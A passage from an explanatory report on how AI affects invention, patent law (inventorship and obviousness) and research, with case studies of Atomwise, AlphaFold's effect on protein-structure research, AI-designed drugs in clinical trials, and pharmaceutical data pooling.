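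Nixon Peabody's examples show where the line might fall. A scientist who gives an AI genetic data from particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet stated conditions has a fairly strong case. A scientist who asks for every possible treatment in all the cancer data would need to show creative selection or testing afterward. Claude's enzyme search, which by Anthropic's account had little human direction, is closer to the second example. A company that described a patented invention that way would give its opponents useful evidence.

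When an invention has no clear human inventor, the firm suggests considering trade secrecy instead of a patent. If the genetic evidence also applies to AI-generated findings, secrecy harms follow-on research more than a published patent does, so a strict inventorship rule could make those findings harder for other researchers to build on.

### Ordinary skill when everyone has AI

An invention must also be more than an obvious step. Examiners judge this by imagining a "person having ordinary skill in the art", a typical practitioner who knows the relevant literature. The more capable they assume this person is, the more inventions count as obvious. Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, asks whether every invention would become unpatentable if that person had generative AI. Mitchell argues that the standard was designed around the human brain and may not fit inventions made by machines.

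The USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described wide disagreement among earlier commenters about how AI should affect judgments of obviousness. Some thought using AI should not make an invention any more obvious. Others wanted examiners to treat an AI's contribution as obvious automatically, or to presume so until the applicant proved otherwise. Still others said the existing test was adequate because the level of ordinary skill has always risen as new tools spread, although AI had not yet reached every field.

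The USPTO also asked about AI-generated publications. A company could, for example, post millions of machine-written chemical formulas online. Examiners normally presume that the ordinary practitioner knows the relevant published work and that a published description is workable. Applied strictly, those presumptions could prevent a chemist who later makes one of the compounds and discovers a use for it from patenting it, even if nobody had read the list.

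Private data make the standard even harder to set. A drug company might train a model on its own records of a million failed compounds and use it to find a useful molecule in an afternoon. A typical chemist without those records could not have done so. If examiners assume only the chemist's usual tools, the company can patent a molecule it found with little effort, and its data advantage also becomes a patent advantage. If they assume access to the company's model, the molecule is obvious, but so is a similar one that a small firm found through years of laboratory work. US law does not let the way an invention was made count against a patent, so examiners cannot directly hold the company's lack of effort against it.

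The USPTO has not resolved this, and examiners still have no special rule for a practitioner who uses AI. The office's 2024 update to its general guidance on obviousness avoided the subject, as the law firm Manatt observed in *U.S. Patent Office Updates Guidance on Obviousness but Sidesteps Use of AI*. In April 2026 the office's list of current AI guidance, *Artificial intelligence resources*, had an entry on inventorship but none on obviousness, and no AI-specific guidance on obviousness appears to have followed. Messinger reports in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* (the acronym stands for the person of ordinary skill) that officials have said the office's own AI tools apply the conventional standard.

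### Cheaper invention or cheaper imitation

Mitchell objects that nobody can say whether patents should become stronger or weaker without knowing what AI makes cheaper. If it mainly lowers the cost of invention, inventors have less to recover and weaker protection will often be enough, but if it mainly lowers the cost of copying, they need stronger protection.

The earlier example shows both effects. If AI cuts the cost of the research tool from 10 to 4, fees of just over 2 per product are enough to pay for it. But if AI also lets competitors copy each finished product, reducing the product's value to its developer from 8 to 5, each company gains only 3 before fees. The two companies together could then pay at most 6, which covers a tool that costs 4 but not one that costs 10.

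Mitchell's example is a news aggregator, which uses machine learning to match readers with articles. It offers a new service, but some publishers see it as copying. Publishers can block an aggregator with a small file on their websites, so the two sides settle much of the conflict through contracts and technology, without new law. That works less well when a few aggregators control so much of the audience that a publisher would lose too many readers by leaving.

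Alexander Cuntz, Carsten Fink and Hansueli Stamm, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization and the Swiss patent office, doubt that invention will become cheap enough to remove the need for patents. *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024) considers a case in which AI replaces human inventors entirely and nobody can patent the results. Innovation would not suffer if inventing were the only cost. But a company still has to turn an invention into a product, which in pharmaceuticals takes years of clinical trials that often fail. The economists also point out that research spending was still rising.

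The answer probably differs by industry. Cuntz and colleagues cite surveys in which electronics firms relied mostly on being first to market, while life science firms relied mostly on patents. A uniform change to patent law in response to AI would therefore affect drug companies, whose largest costs come after the invention, far more than chipmakers.

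## Is research moving toward prediction? The case of drug discovery

Before a drug company can start clinical trials, it has to find a molecule worth testing, which usually means trying thousands of them in the laboratory. Cockburn and colleagues thought that much research is a similar search, done by skilled people, in which each extra attempt is expensive. A deep learning system takes a large investment to build, but each further prediction costs very little. They therefore expected research organizations to spend less on specialists and more on AI.

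### The cost of a search

Suppose a laboratory test costs $100 per molecule, and a company could instead spend $2 million on an AI system that screens molecules for $0.10 each. For n molecules, laboratory testing costs 100n dollars and the AI system costs 2,000,000 + 0.1n. The costs are equal when n = 2,000,000 / 99.9, or about 20,000 molecules.

| Molecules screened | Laboratory tests | Own AI system | Rented system at $1 each |
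|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $500,000 | $2,000,500 | $5,000 |
| 20,000 | $2 million | $2.002 million | $20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $100 million | $2.1 million | $1 million |

A company that has to build its own system saves money only if its program is large, which puts small firms at a disadvantage. Renting reverses this, since the firm with 5,000 molecules pays 1 percent of its former laboratory bill. Cockburn and his co-authors expected either effect, depending on who can get the data and algorithms.

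The example assumes that a prediction is as good as a test. In practice the company would still test the most promising molecules, but testing 500 of them adds $50,000, which barely changes the break-even point. A system that overlooks the best molecule does more damage, because no saving on screening makes up for a missed drug. Cheaper search doesn't have to mean fewer scientists either. A company that can afford to screen a million molecules may find more that deserve laboratory work, and Cockburn and his co-authors also expected AI to open up problems that researchers had considered intractable.

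### What became of Atomwise

The 2019 chapter opens with Atomwise, a start-up that used neural networks to predict which molecules would act on a biological target. The company reported that its networks "far surpass" docking software, which simulates how a molecule fits into a protein. Cockburn and his co-authors noted that no drug found this way had reached the market, and they treated Atomwise as an example of a new approach whether or not the company succeeded.

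For years Atomwise offered its technology to others through hundreds of partnerships. In 2023 it turned to developing its own drugs, as Endpoints News reported in *'Faster isn't better'*. Atomwise announced that its first candidate would block TYK2, a protein involved in many inflammatory diseases. The company is now called Numerion Labs. According to YesPress' *Numerion Labs*, it can screen 10 billion molecules in under 30 seconds. At $0.10 per molecule, that search would cost $1 billion, so a prediction must actually cost far less than in the example above. The Web Radar's *Numerion Labs* still describes the company as preclinical, meaning its own drugs have not reached human trials.

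Atomwise made searching very cheap but did not produce a medicine, which suggests that the search was not the main obstacle. Its change of business also fits Scotchmer's account of research tools, in which toolmakers struggle to collect a share of the value of their users' discoveries. A toolmaker that develops its own drugs keeps the whole gain, but if many do so, small firms may find fewer good tools to rent.

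### Specialists and the double helix

Cockburn and his co-authors also worried about the people whose work AI would replace. If a newcomer can get results from a trained model, fewer researchers may spend years mastering one field, and some breakthroughs depend on that mastery. They thought replacing skilled technical staff on a large scale could even "break science" in some fields by disrupting the careers that make long training worthwhile.

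Their other concern was scientific understanding. Scientists have traditionally looked for a small number of causes behind a phenomenon, whereas a neural network can predict the phenomenon without identifying any. Cockburn and his co-authors imagined a network that is trained on X-ray images and quickly discovers the double helix structure of DNA. Someone would probably still need broad knowledge of biology to notice that the structure suggests how living things pass on traits. The example suits the specialized networks of 2017 better than current systems, which can also read the biological literature.

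### AlphaFold and the laboratory

Google DeepMind has since built something close to that imagined network. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that make it up. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In a regular competition between prediction methods, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 out of 100 before 2018. In 2020, the second version of AlphaFold averaged nearly 90, which is about as accurate as an experiment.

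DeepMind trained AlphaFold on public data. In July 2021 it released the code and about 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later it expanded the free database to more than 200 million. Cockburn and his co-authors expected AI to lower barriers under these conditions, so AlphaFold is a good test of whether readily available predictions replace laboratory work.

Research has not moved toward prediction so far. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, examined 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of deposits barely changed after AlphaFold's release. More than 60 percent of the structures deposited near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so scientists were not just finishing old projects. The leading journals kept publishing deposited structures at a similar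 rate. Laboratories also did not move noticeably toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts poorly, although Hill and Stein cite work by Qian that finds such a shift within narrow classes of protein.

One explanation is that predictions are not good enough to replace experiments. Hill and Stein cite an earlier comparison which found that AlphaFold misplaces about 10 percent of the amino acids it places with very high confidence. AlphaFold also typically shows a protein in one default shape, while a drug researcher may need the shape the protein takes when a particular molecule binds to it. Another explanation is that structural biologists prefer to keep doing the work they trained for. The journals' continued interest counts against this, but Hill and Stein do not rule it out.

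Laboratories use the predictions as a starting point for experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers reconstruct a protein's shape from the pattern of scattered X-rays, which is easier if they begin with the known shape of a similar protein. Hill and Stein looked at structures for which researchers had worked this way and named their starting model. By the end of the period, researchers had started from an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the structures that had no similar laboratory structure, compared with 10 percent of the rest.

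### From new structures to new research

Hill and Stein measured the effect on other research by comparing proteins that already had a laboratory structure with those that did not. AlphaFold's predictions added little for the first group, about 8 percent of the 546,646 proteins in the sample, but supplied new information about the rest. They counted the papers about each protein from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that reported structures. The two groups had followed similar trends before AlphaFold's release. Afterward, basic research on the proteins without earlier structures rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the others, with the largest increases in 2024.

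That is good evidence that predictions redirect research, though the increase starts from a low base. Before the release, proteins with laboratory structures had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as those without, so they still receive far more attention.

Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug development toward the newly predicted proteins within three years. They used a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules bind to a protein, one of the first steps toward a drug. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave many of their tests unpublished, so Hill and Stein could have missed an early response inside companies.

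They suggest that a protein's structure alone gives a company too little reason to start work on a drug. Someone must first show that the protein matters in a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals. In one of their examples, from basic biology, Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilization, but not how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for a little-known protein, Tmem81, led the team to propose that three sperm proteins act together, and further experiments supported the idea. The prediction was valuable to people who already understood the problem, much as Cockburn and his co-authors argued about the double helix.

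There is less evidence on careers. Among the studies Hill and Stein review, Cavalli found that laboratories in the same field led by life scientists hired more computer scientists after the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018. Yu found that the most productive structural biologists were the most likely to adopt AlphaFold2, which widened the citation gap between them and their colleagues. Neither result shows that junior researchers have lost their route to senior positions. But a student who started a doctorate when the predictions came out has only recently finished, so any damage to training would barely show yet.

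### Does AI widen research or narrow it?

AI learns from past research, so it might work best on topics that scientists have already studied and draw them back to those topics. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) argue in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that the result depends on where a tool helps most, which they measure by dividing a project's chance of success with the tool by its chance without it. Suppose a tool raises the chance from 60 to 66 percent for a familiar protein and from 5 to 10 percent for an unfamiliar one. The ratios are 1.1 and 2, so a researcher who was undecided between the two now has a reason to choose the unfamiliar protein. If the tool instead raised the chances to 90 and 6 percent, the ratios would be 1.5 and 1.2, and the researcher would have a reason to choose the familiar one.

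They place AlphaFold in the first category. Before its release, the share of laboratory structures that covered novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend, an estimate that assumes the decline would otherwise have continued. The change was concentrated among papers that cite AlphaFold and proteins whose structures it predicts with confidence. In later research that uses structures, work on previously neglected human genes rose by 29 percent compared with 2020.

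*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) is less encouraging and provides the best evidence that AI narrows research. Mohnen and Gans measured how much of each of 530,495 proteins AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, deposits of laboratory structures rose by 41 percent, and follow-up deposits on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64 percent. These figures compare proteins with more and less usable prediction, so they are compatible with Hill and Stein's nearly flat total.

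The number of proteins whose structures were solved for the first time did not increase, and the newly solved proteins were more similar to ones laboratories already knew. Structures from new protein families became less common, as did structures with new kinds of fold. Laboratories instead produced more structures of proteins in alternative shapes or bound to other molecules. These structures are useful to drug researchers, and AlphaFold itself supplies few of them.

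All three studies found that laboratories kept experimenting and used predictions to help them. Hill and Stein, like Sun and colleagues, also found that research using structures spread to less-studied proteins. The findings differ on which proteins laboratories chose for their own experiments, partly because the studies use different definitions. Sun and colleagues put proteins in the same group if their sequences are at least 70 percent identical, and call a structure novel if its group had none until recently. A protein that is 60 percent identical to a solved one can therefore be novel in their study, while Mohnen and Gans would class it as close to what is already known. A halt in a decline is also a weaker finding than an increase. AlphaFold seems to have broadened the range of proteins studied by scientists who use structures, and may have narrowed the range for those who produce them.

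### What companies that adopt AI spend

The prediction that capital would replace labor applies to companies as well as laboratories. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not yet adopted it, using records of when companies installed AI products. Their sample contained 2,600 listed US firms and 791,040 patents filed from 2011 to 2021. After adoption, firms filed more patents, and those patents received more citations. The firms spent more on research and development, but their capital expenditure did not change significantly. They also employed more inventors and hired more people who had never been named on a patent.

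This does not look like a shift from labor to capital, and the hiring of first-time inventors is mildly reassuring about careers. But the test is not decisive, because companies usually record AI subscriptions as operating or research expenses and so can depend heavily on AI without any rise in capital expenditure. The AI products in the study were also not necessarily research tools, and the patents end in 2021, before language models were widely used.

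The effect was no stronger in large firms, contrary to what the $2 million example would suggest. This may be because the study counts products that firms installed, and they presumably bought many of these from vendors that spread the development cost over many customers. The effect was stronger in firms with a narrow range of business. Acharya and colleagues suggest that such firms have more consistent data, which would make the quality of a company's data more important than the amount.

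Adopters' patents also give mixed evidence on whether their research narrowed. Adopters combined ideas from more distant fields, but a larger share of their patents built on technology they already had.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

As of November 18, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Three candidates have come furthest:

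| Drug and condition | Role of AI | Results so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Machine learning combined with physics simulation to assess over 13,000 compounds | In two Phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin at week 16, against 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision expected in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Generative AI proposed both the target and the molecule | In a 71-patient trial, patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 mL of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL | Phase 3 results expected in October 2029 |
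| GB-0895, severe asthma | AI optimized an antibody | Phase 3 trials under way | Results expected from late 2028 |

Zasocitinib may become the first approved drug linked to AI, but it is a weak example of discovery by AI. Nimbus Therapeutics, which found it, aimed at a known target, TYK2, which Atomwise later chose too. Nimbus's head of research has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Takeda still paid $4 billion for the drug in 2022, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off With ‘Best-in-Class’ Phase III Plaque Psoriasis*. AJMC (2026) reported serious adverse events in 3 percent of patients who took it and fewer than 1 percent of those on placebo, though Takeda saw no notable new safety signals. Rentosertib is a better test of AI as a method of invention, but the evidence on it so far comes from 71 patients over 12 weeks.

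Some AI projects have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find the target for a drug to treat the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial. Bilodeau reported in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026) that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but that this advantage might not last.

A better Phase 1 record would also raise the overall success rate only modestly. By the FDA's figures, about 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 percent of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of the remainder pass Phase 3, so 6 or 7 drugs out of every 100 pass all three. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 90 percent and changed nothing else, 7 to 9 would pass. To improve the odds much, AI has to improve the choice of targets and predict whether a drug will work in patients, which is harder than finding a molecule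 that binds.

Investors are funding AI drug discovery before it has been proven. Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, raised $5 billion in 2026, but doubts that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

### Data that companies pay to produce

Some of the data that would improve drug design are in companies' private archives, and competitors have begun to pool them. In October 2025 Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex joined AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson in a project to train OpenFold3, an open model similar to AlphaFold. Each company contributes several thousand laboratory structures of proteins bound to small molecules.

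The companies share the results of training the model without sharing their structures, which stay on their own computers. Software from the Berlin firm Apheris sends the model to each company, trains it there and brings back only the changes to the model, which it then combines. Takeda and Bristol Myers Squibb both take part, even though Takeda's zasocitinib would compete with a Bristol Myers Squibb drug.

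Cockburn and his co-authors feared that competitors would hoard their data, but this project shows that competitors can sometimes pool it without being legally required to. Pooling may not help new firms, however. A start-up without thousands of structures has little to offer in return for membership, and if the members kept the improved model to themselves, pooling could make it harder for new firms to enter the market.

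Forcing such companies to share their data would be harder to justify than forcing a search engine or a store to do so. In the abstract of their working paper, Cockburn and colleagues wrote of "passively generated" datasets, whereas companies produce drug data deliberately and at high cost. Mohnen and Gans put the cost of a single protein structure at $100,000 to $300,000, although much of the work can be reused for further structures of the same protein. Forced sharing would therefore discourage drug companies from producing data more than it would a search engine or a store.

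The Protein Data Bank grew under a milder rule. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their protein structures there if they want to publish papers about them. A company that prefers secrecy can decline to publish, so the rule doesn't force it to share its structures.

Data-sharing rules cannot supply data that nobody has produced. Mohnen and Gans argue that a structure from an unfamiliar protein family is especially useful for training later AI systems, but that the laboratory that determines it may capture little of that value. Governments can pay for such work directly. From 2000, the US Protein Structure Initiative targeted proteins from large families with no known structure. The work was slow and expensive. Fewer than 3 percent of the targets became structures in the archive, and each structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000.
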